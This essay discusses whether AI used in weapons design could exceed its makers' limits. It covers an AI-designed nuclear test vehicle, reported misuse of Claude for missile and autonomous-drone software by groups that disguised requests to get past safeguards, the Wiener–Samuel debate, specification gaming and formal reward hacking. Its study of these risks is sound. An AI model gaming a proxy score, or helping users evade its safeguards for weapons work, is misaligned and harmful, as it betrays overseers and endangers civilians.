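# Whether AI that builds weapons could exceed its designers' limits, and the case for bounded or open-ended machines

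## How AI is used to build weapons, and what the worry is

Engineers use artificial intelligence (AI) to help design weapons, programmers use it to write the software that steers them, and some armed forces use it to pick out targets. People have long worried that a machine with a military goal will go beyond what its makers specified or wanted. This worry takes several forms, which are easier to tell apart through real cases.

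### A test vehicle from the nuclear laboratories

In May 2026, scientists from the US nuclear weapons laboratories dropped two cone-shaped vehicles from a high-altitude balloon over an Army range in Utah. They were small versions of Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that the laboratories designed with the help of AI. Aires Tide carries instruments to measure the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would meet on the way to its target, and is not itself a warhead. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests*, the team made it to demonstrate a concept and does not plan to produce it. Sandia says openly that the concept leads to new weapons systems that take far less time and money to create.

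Daniel Turner, who led the project at Sandia, described the design work in SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*. The team connected an AI system to the simulation programs that engineers already used. An engineer might want a structure that holds the payload in a certain place and keeps it from heating up as the vehicle passes through the atmosphere. The AI would simulate possible structures, check and compare the results, and return a range of options. It worked on the vehicle's internal shape, the position of its sensors and power connections, and its resistance to heat and stress. Engineers used to set up and evaluate each scenario by hand.

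People decided what the vehicle was for and what its structure had to do, and the options came back to them. They also picked the alloy and printing method and ran the wind tunnel and drop tests.

Sandia says that the laboratories designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months, from October 2025 to March 2026, compared with about two years for the usual process. That makes the project a little under five times faster. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the US nuclear stockpile, gives a higher figure, announcing a product "15 times cheaper and seven times faster" than traditional manufacturing would give (NNSA, 2026). Sandia agrees on the cost. Much of the saving came from 3D printing, since the team printed the 11-foot body as seven nested pieces at once, in less than six days. Neither Sandia nor NNSA separates the AI's contribution from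 the printer's. NNSA counts both drops, from 32,000 feet, as successes. The team recovered one of the two vehicles.

Aires Tide is the first product of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The programme links AI to the supercomputers, experiments and data of the Department of Energy, whose laboratories do both basic science and weapons work. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven challenges concerning nuclear weapons and national security among the first 26 the department published. Several of the seven are defensive, such as tracing radioactive material after an incident, while another aims to speed the handover from nuclear weapon designers to producers. A longer list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, includes "Accelerating Design of Weapon Components and Systems" along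 with entries on childhood cancer and the electricity grid. In October 2026, the programme's first-year total was 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general).

### Missile software in Yemen

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the other case, a group in northern Yemen with three rocket and missile programmes. The group used Claude Code, a version of Anthropic's Claude that writes and runs computer programs, in place of human software engineers to develop guidance software. They ran several copies at once. One wrote code, another did research, and a third reviewed the code.

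Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, and the group tried to hide what the software was for. The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the group asked Claude to work out what went wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. The company banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that run without Claude.

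It is hard to judge how much closer AI brought these people to a missile, because Anthropic could see their sessions with Claude but little of the wider programme. The company thinks its models are becoming more useful for such work. Its head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that a year earlier the models would not have been as good at improving drone or missile software. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that only a few highly trained experts could do before. In *Using AI for Weapons Development* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier predicted more such cases.

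All of this concerns misuse rather than a machine that exceeds its designers. People in Yemen got past Anthropic's limits by disguising their requests for missile software, and they obtained some of it. The military goal was theirs throughout, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that Claude went further than they asked.

The word "designers" is ambiguous, though. Anthropic designed Claude, and the group in Yemen was designing a missile with it. Claude's output broke one of Anthropic's rules but was just what the group wanted. So anyone who claims that a machine has gone too far has to say whose limit it crossed. The American laboratories did similar work with permission. Brandon Williams (2026), the head of NNSA, writes in *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle* that the commercial AI model behind Aires Tide was supplied under licence, with guardrails specially configured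 for national security work, and ran on classified computers with no connection to outside networks.

### Designing a weapon, programming it, and deciding to use it

Williams also thinks AI can do good in designing and building warheads, but he says the decision to use them belongs to the President alone. Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher whom Scientific American interviewed, describes a range of AI uses, from checking the grammar of a policy memo to controlling nuclear launches. He says that nobody is proposing to put AI in charge of launches, and that the Genesis plans fall somewhere in between.

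It is sensible to distinguish the three activities because they can go wrong in different ways. A bad design for a test vehicle has to get through an engineer's review, printing and wind tunnel tests before it can do any harm. Faults in guidance software may appear only in flight. If a machine makes a bad decision to fire, there may be no later chance to correct it.

A programmer can write the decision to attack into a weapon's software. Anthropic describes a second group, based in Russia and probably freelance, that used Claude to build software for a swarm of attack drones. The group designed it so that a small onboard AI model could choose targets, including people, and order the detonation with no human involved. It had tested the software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. The design is alarming, but a drone that worked this way would be doing what its makers intended.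 Autonomy by itself is therefore no evidence that a weapon has exceeded its designers' limits.

Even when a human approves a target, it can be unclear whether the human or the machine made the decision. Autonomous weapons are usually defined narrowly, as weapons that select and engage targets without human supervision. In a separate Scientific American article, the researcher Peter Asaro discusses two Israeli systems, Lavender and Gospel, which reportedly use AI to produce very long lists of targets for a human operator to approve. These systems fall outside the narrow definition, but in Asaro's view the targeting is already automated. The argument over where to draw such lines has reached the US government. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) describes how a contract dispute between the Department of Defense and Anthropic, which began in February 2026, grew into a confrontation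 over who sets the legal, ethical and safety limits for machines in war.

### Seven terms

An *objective* is the result a designer asks for, usually a number to raise or lower. In Turner's example, the engineer wants the payload to stay cool, so a natural objective is the lowest possible payload temperature. A *constraint* is a condition that every acceptable design must meet, however well it scores on the objective. In this example, the payload has to sit in a certain place. Let x be a design and T(x) the highest payload temperature that the simulation predicts for it. The task is to find the x with the smallest T(x) among designs that hold the payload in that place.

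The *specification* is everything the designers tell the system or build into it: the objective, the constraints, the test conditions and the instructions. Engineers also use the word for a formal document, like the one Anthropic reports a user in China had Claude draft for a naval defence system. The wider meaning matters more here, because it excludes anything the engineers want but never give the system. If the Aires Tide engineers had also wanted a technician to be able to reach the sensors with a spanner, but nobody had entered that requirement, a design with the sensors sealed inside would still have met the specification in full.

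An *optimiser* is a process that searches many options for the one that scores highest on a stated objective. A simple one changes one dimension of a design, runs a simulation, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. It does not need to understand language or what the object is for. Peterson's *Driving Design with Cognitive Simulation* describes software at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that searches over dozens of design parameters at once. Livermore, one of the partners in Aires Tide, did work of this general kind on the test vehicle. Its *AI at LLNL* lists using AI to optimise the payload, along with modelling and simulation.

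*Training* gives a system an ability through examples rather than steps written by a programmer. A training program adjusts the many numbers inside the system until its outputs fit the examples well. The Russian drone group trained an image classifier on combat footage to sort what a camera sees into "enemy" and "friendly". Nobody wrote a rule for what a friendly vehicle looks like, so the classifier uses whatever rule it learned from the footage, and its makers may not be able to state that rule.

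A *model* is a system, produced by training, that turns an input, such as a question or an image, into an output. Aires Tide's engineers used one from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Engineers also call a simulation a model. When Turner says that the AI "runs some models", he means simulations of heat and stress.

An *AI agent* is a model that takes a series of actions with software tools to complete a task. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built a team of three agents (a manager, a researcher and a planner) that generates flight paths for military mission planning. The Yemen group used Claude Code as an agent. *Multi-Agent Design Assistant for the Simulation of Inertial Fusion Energy* (Shachar, Sterbentz and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that Livermore researchers built to help with design work in computer simulations of fusion energy. The system that Turner describes also fits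 the definition, though its tools were simulations and its final product was a set of options for an engineer to look at.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

The worry that an AI weapon builder will go beyond its makers can mean two things. The weak claim is that the machine will produce designs or actions its makers did not foresee. The strong claim is that it will pursue a military goal past limits its makers meant to hold.

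To support the weak claim, one only has to show what the makers expected and that the machine did something else. Turner speaks of "revolutionary new designs", and in Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), scientists at Los Alamos say that AI models approach hard problems in unexpected ways. In fusion research, a design search changed all its parameters at once, which one of its developers calls "not something that a human would do" in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Breaking the ICE*. Engineers use a search largely because it can find designs they would not have foreseen.

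The strong claim requires evidence of three things: the makers set, or at least intended, a limit beforehand; the machine crossed it; and the crossing came from how the machine pursued its goal, not from a person's request. Aires Tide does not meet the second condition, since neither NNSA nor Sandia reports that the AI overstepped anything. The Yemen case does not meet the third. Incidents outside weapons work come closer, such as those in which AI agents under test broke into computer systems that their testers never meant them to touch.

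An AI can both produce novel designs and break its designers' limits, but evidence of one is not evidence of the other. A strange-looking bracket that no engineer would have drawn can stay within every limit the designers care about. An AI could also cross a serious limit by ordinary means, such as using a password someone left in a file.

People at the laboratories tend to reject the strong claim outright. "They think we're building Skynet; that's not what's going on here at all," Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons at Los Alamos, told Vox, referring to the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to help run the laboratory's particle accelerator, called it "just more math". Webster is surely right about what the staff are trying to build, but the strong claim is about machines that depart from their makers' intentions, so good intentions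 cannot settle it. Scheinker's remark does not settle it either, because an optimiser is also just mathematics, and it will seal the sensors inside the vehicle unless someone has ruled that out.

The better reason for calm about Aires Tide is that the AI proposed options, but people chose among them and tested the result in the air. How much protection this gives depends on how carefully people examine the AI's proposals. Lin warns, particularly about the assessment of nuclear attacks, that many people mistake AI for "an oracle that can tell you truth".

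## What it means for a machine to exceed its designers' limits

Scheinker's remark that AI is "just more math" is a recent version of the old objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. If the objection is right, a machine crosses a limit only when its makers have told it to, even if by mistake. People have argued over this since before anyone built an electronic computer, and in 1960 two prominent Americans argued over it with nuclear war in mind.

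### Whether a machine can originate anything

The English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote the best-known statement of the objection in an 1843 note on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretension to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", as quoted in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Can computers surprise us?*.

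A century later, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that Lovelace had evidence only about the machines of her own day. He then restated her point as the claim that a machine can never take us by surprise, and answered that machines often surprised him. He blamed some of these surprises on his own careless calculation. But he also pointed out that the claim wrongly assumes that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. Nobody can tell the best opening move in chess just from knowing the rules, and a programmer can likewise know every line of a program without knowing what it will do.

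The Ada Lovelace Institute essay calls this restatement peculiar, because Lovelace wrote about originating something and Turing answered about surprising someone. The criticism is fair, since surprise depends on the observer as much as the machine. A boiler that bursts surprises its owner without originating anything. Turing did show that makers cannot foresee everything their machines will do, which is enough for the weak claim about AI weapon builders. He offered only an analogy for the further possibility. A neutron entering an atomic pile from outside causes a disturbance that soon dies away if the pile is below critical size, but keeps growing if the pile is large enough. Turing asked whether a machine's response to an idea could keep growing in the same way, and he proposed building machines that learn.

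In his 1952 paper *Can a Mechanical Chess-Player Outplay its Designer?*, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that it could. If the designer is a mediocre player, any advice he writes into the machine will be mediocre too. But he can also have the machine make random changes to the way it plays, keep the changes that lead to wins and drop the rest. He only needs to recognise a win, which is much easier than knowing how to get one. The skill then comes from variation and selection, as adaptation does in Darwin's account of evolution. The designer still supplies the test for what counts as winning, and Wiener's worry about war machines concerns that test.

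### Wiener's argument about a war machine

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) held that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and rejected the view that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The field grew partly out of his wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns.

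Wiener's evidence came from game-playing programs. A simple program scores each possible move using fixed weights for things like pieces gained and freedom to move, then plays the move with the highest score. Opponents find such a program rigid. A learning program periodically reviews past games, works out which weights would have best fitted the wins, and plays on with those, so tricks that used to beat it may stop working. Wiener reported that such a program could beat the man who wrote it at checkers (draughts) after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He concluded that such machines escape the "completely effective control" of their makers. This overstates the checkers result, because the programmer has given up the choice of strategy but can still switch the computer off.

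Wiener then argued that even if people may eventually be able to understand any machine, it may have finished its task by then. A driver who reacts too slowly will hit the wall even with good brakes. An operator who has a way to stop a machine must also know when to use it. Wiener compared an operator without that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because no signals arrive about the position of the limbs. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner could be bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

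Nuclear missiles had made the point about speed urgent. Hong (2004) explains in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that a president who sent bombers had two or three hours before they reached the point of no return. With missiles, the decision took a few minutes and nobody could reverse it. Wiener thought it quite possible that learning machines would one day help decide when to launch them.

Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear war. Wiener observed that the wars needed to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. Weapons also change so fast that old experience would be out of date. The machine would therefore have to learn from war games, much as officers do.

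Every war game has a rule for deciding who won. If the rule differs from what the country wants, Wiener argued, the machine may well find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival. To take a crude example, if a game awards points for each enemy missile destroyed and subtracts none for cities lost at home, giving up the cities to destroy a few more missiles would raise the score.

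Let s(p) be the points that a policy p earns in the game, and v(p) what that policy is worth to the country. The machine searches for the p with the highest s(p) and does not measure v(p). The officers who wrote the rules may have checked that s and v agree on every policy they could think of. But the point of using a learning machine is to find policies they did not think of, and nobody has checked those. If the machine also acts faster than anyone can follow, people may not discover that s and v disagree until it has caused a disaster.

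Wiener concluded that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into such a machine is the one they "really desire". He had been making much the same point for a decade. In a 1949 essay for the *New York Times*, which the paper never ran, he predicted that machines would do what people ask, which may differ from what people ought to ask. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* recounts the episode.

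The war-game argument requires a machine that learns, a faulty rule for victory, authority to act, and actions too fast to stop, but it does not require the machine to want anything. An army that removes any one of these four conditions avoids the disaster. For example, a machine that only advises cannot carry out a ruinous policy it recommends, though somebody must still read the recommendation with care. The argument is best read as a list of conditions under which a war machine is dangerous. It does not estimate how likely they are to occur together.

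Wiener mixed this argument with a weaker one. People want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". A clever Greek slave might end up running the life of a dull Roman master. The comparison works only if the machine, like the slave, has wishes of its own, and Wiener gave no reason to think it would.

His fairy tales divide in the same way. The genie in the *Arabian Nights* has vowed to destroy the fisherman who frees him, so his will is hostile. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 on a magic talisman and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. The talisman grants exactly what he asked for, without hostility, as the war machine would.

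### Samuel's reply, and his checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written a checkers program that could learn, replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer set. In his view, anyone who thinks otherwise believes either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

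This argument answers the genie and Greek slave examples well, but it is much weaker against the war game, where the machine's policy sacrifices cities for points. The programmer intended the machine to score points, and the intention to sacrifice the cities follows from that by rules the programmer laid down. This makes it a subsidiary intention in exactly Samuel's sense, so his account describes how Wiener's disaster would happen and gives no reason to think it would not.

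Samuel's own program is the fairest test of his reply. Samuel had described it in the *IBM Journal* in July 1959. The program looked at least three moves ahead, and sometimes as many as twenty, on the assumption that its opponent would always make the reply that was worst for it. It then scored the positions it could reach. In simplified form, the score of a position b was

V(b) = P(b) + w₁f₁(b) + w₂f₂(b) + … + w₁₆f₁₆(b)

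P(b) is the program's advantage in pieces. Each f measures another feature of the position, such as how well the kings control the centre, and each w is the weight the program gives that feature.

The program learned the weights by comparing its own scores. If looking ahead later in the game gave a better score than it had given an earlier position, it treated the earlier score as too low and tended to raise the weights of the features that had counted in the program's favour. It could also replace a feature that seemed useless with another from a list of 38 that Samuel had supplied. To practise, it played both sides, which Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Alpha's weights changed during each game, while Beta's stayed fixed. When Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights.

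The program played extremely poorly in its first seven practice games. By the third set of seven, fairly good amateurs who tried it found it "tricky but beatable", and after 28 games it seemed to be approaching the level of a better-than-average player. Samuel then revised the program and ran a second series. After 13 or 14 games, the program had identified many features that started with the wrong sign, so it had been counting good things as bad or bad things as good.

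Samuel states at the start of his paper that a computer can learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program. He gives no scores from games against himself, so the only evidence is his own statement, though he had little reason to understate his own skill. The program's advantage was also uneven. After 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one when the lone king sat in a double corner.

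Samuel supplied the rules, the list of features and the learning procedure, but not the weights, whose correct values and signs he describes as unknown. Lovelace had written that a machine can do whatever we know how to order it to perform. Samuel did not know how to order a computer to play better than he did, only how to order it to learn. The weights followed from the program's instructions and the games it played, so they were in the program all along in the sense that every theorem is already in the axioms. That does not ensure that the programmer knows what is there.

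Samuel was right, however, about the program's purpose. The program could change the sign of any weight except P, which he fixed himself because it defined the program's task. If someone reversed that sign, he wrote, the program would play "give-away" checkers, trying to lose its pieces, and would only get better at it with practice. So learning gave this machine no purpose of its own. Wiener could have used the same fact, since it means that a machine with the wrong purpose does not learn to correct it.

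A footnote in the paper comes even closer to Wiener's view. The program learned by making its present scores agree with its later ones. Samuel points out that the scores would agree perfectly if they measured something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, but they would then have nothing to do with good play. He closed this loophole by making the program count pieces. AI researchers now call it specification gaming when a system exploits such a loophole, and Samuel had seen the possibility a year before he wrote his reply.

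Samuel remained critical of Wiener. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, declared the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Commenting on a 1952 paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) complained of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. But he judged one sentence in that paper still valid after nearly thirty years. Wiener had written that the danger of machines did not come from any will of their own, and that they merely embody "our own stupidities and shortcomings". A war machine that ruins its country because somebody wrote a bad scoring rule would clearly embody human stupidity, so the two men disagreed less about the war game than either of them thought.

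### Four senses of exceeding

They talked past each other largely because a machine can exceed its designers' limits in at least four ways, and each man had different ones in mind.

A machine exceeds its designers in *performance* when it does a task better than they can. Samuel's program did this at checkers, and a pocket calculator does it at arithmetic. A fair comparison between the machine and its designers is enough to show this.

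A machine exceeds its designers' limits in *method* when it reaches its goal by a route they did not foresee. Wiener's learning machines do this with their tactics. Eurisko, a program of the early 1980s, did it by winning a war-game tournament with fleets its human rivals would not have built. Showing that a machine has done this requires a record of what its designers expected.

A machine exceeds its designers' limits in *scope* when it acts on things, or uses resources or authority, that they meant to keep out of its reach. Samuel's program could not do this in any serious way, because it could only move pieces on a board. A design program that ordered materials from a supplier without permission would exceed its scope, even if it ordered the right ones.

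Exceeding in *purpose* means working towards an end that the designers do not want. This is the hardest of the four to define, because "want" has several meanings. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) separates what people say they intend from what they desire and what they value, and points out that even a clearly expressed intention can be misinformed. A general who asks a machine for the most points, and gets them but loses three cities, has what he said he intended but not what he desired. The machine stayed within its purpose if judged by the general's words, but exceeded it by Wiener's standard, which was what people desire.

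An unwanted goal can also get into a machine in different ways. The designers may write it in themselves without seeing what it implies, as in the war game, or the machine may come to pursue a goal that nobody wrote down. Samuel's reply concerns only the second possibility, and he was right to dismiss it for the programs of 1960. He set the purpose of his checkers program by hand, and the learning procedure had no access to it. Modern systems learn far more from training than his program's sixteen weights, so settling whether they can acquire goals this way requires evidence about them, not an argument from 1960.

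Samuel's reply leaves several possibilities open. It gives no reason to doubt that machines outperform their makers, and his own program is evidence that they do. It is also compatible with machines using methods their designers did not foresee. A machine with no will can still act outside its intended scope because its instructions permit something its designers never considered. It can also pursue an unwanted purpose that its designers wrote down by mistake, since that purpose is one of the things they "put in".

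Wiener's case has a gap too, because his evidence about checkers doesn't by itself support the strong claim, that AI weapon builders could cross limits their makers meant to hold. The evidence concerns performance and method, which is enough for the weak claim, but the strong claim concerns scope or purpose. Only the argument about rules for victory connects the evidence to the strong claim, and that argument depends on how good the rules are.

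### Three hard cases

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because their physics model left out a reaction that took place in the fuel. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited atolls and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat outside the declared danger zone, and one of the crew died that September.

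The bomb's effects spread well beyond the area that the planners had set aside, but it did not exceed its limits in scope, because it had no options to choose among and no goal to pursue. Its behavior followed physically from what its designers had built. It exceeded a predicted number, and the danger zone was in the wrong place partly because the planners relied on that prediction. The test also confirms that surprise proves little about originality, since few machines have surprised their makers more and this one originated nothing.

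Castle Bravo is relevant to AI because AI design programs also rely on physics models. If the simulation that predicts a test vehicle's payload temperature leaves something out, the highest-scoring design may fail in flight. People might then blame the AI for exceeding its designers' limits, even though it had searched correctly using a faulty model.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, spread beyond its apparent scope. It was built to damage equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Reporters and researchers widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. Its designers programmed it to do damage only where it found the specific industrial equipment they were targeting, to limit its spread from any one USB stick, and to stop spreading after a date in June 2012. Even so, the security company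 Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers by the end of September 2010, roughly 40% of them outside Iran.

The Stuxnet worm suggests that a machine can exceed its designers' limits without being intelligent. It was fixed code that learned nothing, and in Samuel's sense nothing came out of it that its programmers had not put in. Its check on the equipment kept the damage narrow, and most infected computers were not harmed, but its limits on copying did not keep it near its target.

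Whether this spread counts as exceeding the designers' limits depends on what the worm's authors intended, which they have never said. They may have accepted a wide infection in order to reach a plant with no internet connection. David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* in 2012 that people involved in the programme blamed a programming error for the worm's escape from Natanz. If they were right, the authors did intend a limit on where the worm went. Even then, the case would lend little support to the strong claim, because the worm would have crossed that limit through a mistake in its code, not by finding a way to pursue its goal.

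Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used a program called MegaSyn to search for molecules that might become medicines. The program rewarded predicted usefulness against a disease and penalized predicted toxicity. For a conference in Switzerland on chemical and biological threats, the company's scientists changed the program to reward toxicity. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) reports that in less than six hours the program listed 40,000 molecules that met the scientists' threshold. They included known nerve agents, although the training data did not contain any, and new molecules that the program predicted would be more toxic still. The scientists did not make any of the molecules.

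MegaSyn exceeded its designers in performance, at least at producing candidates, because no chemist could have drawn up such a list in an afternoon. The predictions were not tested in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many were correct. The program also modestly exceeded its designers in method, because the scientists had not expected it to produce the known agents. It did not exceed them in purpose, because the people who ran it chose the purpose and it produced what they asked for.

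In 1959, Samuel noted that reversing the sign of one term would make a checkers program play to lose, with its skill intact. People did almost exactly this to MegaSyn when they reversed its treatment of toxicity, turning a program for finding medicines into one for finding poisons. Samuel could fairly say that the human will was in charge throughout, but that isn't very reassuring if the change is so easy to make. The people who made it were preparing a conference talk, and the next person to make it may intend harm.

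### Malfunction and misuse

Samuel acknowledged that a machine can malfunction, meaning that it fails to carry out its specification, but he set this aside as infrequent. In his own experiments, he had specified that Beta should take over Alpha's weights, but a programming error prevented this during part of the second series. Wiener's bottle factory does not malfunction, because its owner asked for maximum output and the factory produced it.

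In a case of misuse, such as the missile software in Yemen, the harmful purpose comes from a person. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, usefully sorts most of its categories by what the makers of a technology intended and whether the technology serves those intentions well. It has a separate category for harms where no single institution is mainly responsible for the technology that causes them. In those cases, it may be unclear whose limit the machine crossed.

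The same weapon can also involve both misuse of an AI and a machine exceeding its designers' limits. The Russian drone group wanted a weapon that attacks the other side without human approval. Suppose one of its drones attacked the group's own vehicles. Using Claude to build the drone would still be misuse under Anthropic's rules, and the drone would also have crossed a limit that mattered to its builders.

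It would be hard to say what had gone wrong with such a drone. Its image classifier might have learned a poor rule from the combat footage, even though no part had broken and the code was correct. If the drone occasionally mistakes friends for enemies, with no clear pattern, it is inaccurate and its makers need better footage. If it reliably attacks whatever is painted a certain colour, it is competently doing something nobody asked for, which is much closer to exceeding in purpose. Investigators could not tell from a single attack which of these had happened. They would have to test the classifier on many images and look for a pattern in its mistakes.

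## How an optimiser can meet a military objective and miss its purpose

An optimiser can go wrong because its score leaves out something its makers care about, even without the bad examples that can teach a classifier a poor rule. Wiener located this fault in the victory rule of a war game, but part of a military goal can be lost at any of the several stages between someone's intention and a finished design.

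### From an intention to a chosen design

Suppose an air force wants to protect a port from missiles and drones. Much of what its officers want goes unstated, including that airliners can pass overhead safely and that some ammunition remains for the next attack.

Someone then writes a requirement, perhaps that the system must stop at least 90% of incoming weapons. People who write requirements tend to concentrate on what is new or in dispute, so they leave out what seems obvious. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares AI designers to people who draft contracts, since both must turn their intentions into a structure that guides someone or something else. A human contractor who finds a gap in a contract can often guess what the client meant, but an optimiser works only from the score.

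Engineers next turn the requirement into that score. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) rewards a simulated combat aircraft for closing on its opponent, aiming accurately and hitting it with a missile. The aircraft gets no final reward for downing the opponent by ramming, so the designers evidently meant to exclude one unwelcome way to win. The score also includes no check that the other aircraft is an enemy, which is reasonable in a simulated duel but would be a serious omission over a port.

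The engineers must also choose the conditions in which they measure the score. If they use a simulation, it will differ from the world in some respects (a simulator gap). It may lack something that exists in the world, as when Castle Bravo's designers relied on a physics model that was missing a reaction. A simulation can also contain something that the world doesn't. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers. In one, agents in a combat simulation learned to leave the area in which they had control, after which a built-in script, which no real battlefield has, took over and fought for them.

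Finally, somebody picks the design with the best score, but the score does not show how the design earned it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) simulates a robot that can either carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that look clean. Osei wrote one program that always hid the dirt and another that always took it to the bin, and ran both on 20 layouts. The sensor gave them average scores of 24.0 and 23.9, although the first removed no dirt and the second removed an average of 3.6 of the 4 pieces.

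### Two interceptors

Test conditions can determine which weapon an air force buys, as an invented example shows. Interceptor A stops 900 of 1,000 hostile targets and wrongly engages 1 of 10,000 civilian tracks (a track is a radar's running record of one object). Interceptor B stops 950 of the hostile targets but wrongly engages 50 of the civilian tracks. If the test includes only hostile targets, B scores 950 and A scores 900, so the air force buys B.

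If a wrong engagement is as bad as ten missed interceptions, A scores 900 − (10 × 1) = 890 and B scores 950 − (10 × 50) = 450.

The exact penalty for a wrong engagement hardly matters. If it is c points, A scores 900 − c and B scores 950 − 50c, so A is ahead whenever c is more than about 1.02. Anyone who thinks firing at a civilian aircraft is even slightly worse than missing one missile should therefore choose A.

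Which interceptor is better depends heavily on the mix of traffic. If both keep the same error rates and the penalty stays at ten, B is the better choice wherever hostile targets are at least as common as civilian ones, as they might be over a closed stretch of sea. A is much better over a busy port. The hostile-only test gives the right answer for a place with no civilians.

Some officers may object to weighing civilian aircraft against interceptions at all. If each wrong engagement counts as much as ten interceptions, an optimiser would accept 50 more wrong engagements in return for more than 500 more interceptions. Officers who would refuse that exchange can instead set a maximum rate of wrong engagements and exclude every design that exceeds it.

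B meets its specification because the specification includes the test conditions, but it does not do what its designers wanted. It has not malfunctioned, and nobody has misused it. In the terms used for Wiener's war game, the designers wrote in an unwanted purpose without seeing what it implied.

### When a score is safe to optimise

The interceptors have the property that Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use to define a hackable reward. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect on the proxy objective, the measurable score that stands in for the goal, and let J₂(π) be its expected total on the true goal. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

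J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, a change of policy can raise the proxy and lower the true value. Moving from A to B does this.

A proxy can leave something out and still be safe. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot whose owner wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally. If the robot gets one point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, it can't raise its score by choosing rooms that leave the owner worse off. If it gets a point only for the attic, it will rank cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. Roughly, designers can safely leave out details that together matter less than any single thing they include. An air force that leaves civilian aircraft out of its score falls far short of that condition.

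The main theorem covers environments with finitely many situations and actions, where the reward depends only on the current situation and action. It also requires the set of policies to contain an open set, which loosely means that it includes some policy and every small adjustment to that policy. Under these assumptions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same score. So a useful proxy is hackable if it ranks policies at all differently from the true goal.

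The reason is geometric. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. From any starting policy in the open set, one direction of adjustment raises the proxy fastest and another raises the true value fastest. Unless these directions are the same, some adjustment will raise the proxy while lowering the true value. Considering only policies that are close to the best on the proxy does not prevent this, because that set also contains an open set.

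Except in degenerate cases, a finite list of policies always has a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds one small condition that the original theorem needs. The theorem doesn't show engineers how to find that proxy, and the interceptor example has only two designs on its list.

Skalse and colleagues say that their definition may be too strict. It counts any reversal, however small, whether or not a real search would ever find it. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out a looser definition, from a 2024 paper by Laidlaw and others. The proxy must correlate with the true goal under some reference policy, such as the system already in service. Hacking occurs when the policy with the best proxy score does worse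 on the true goal than the reference policy. If the air force already has A, replacing it with B is hacking. If its present system is worth only 400 points, B is an improvement and choosing it is not hacking, even though A would have been better.

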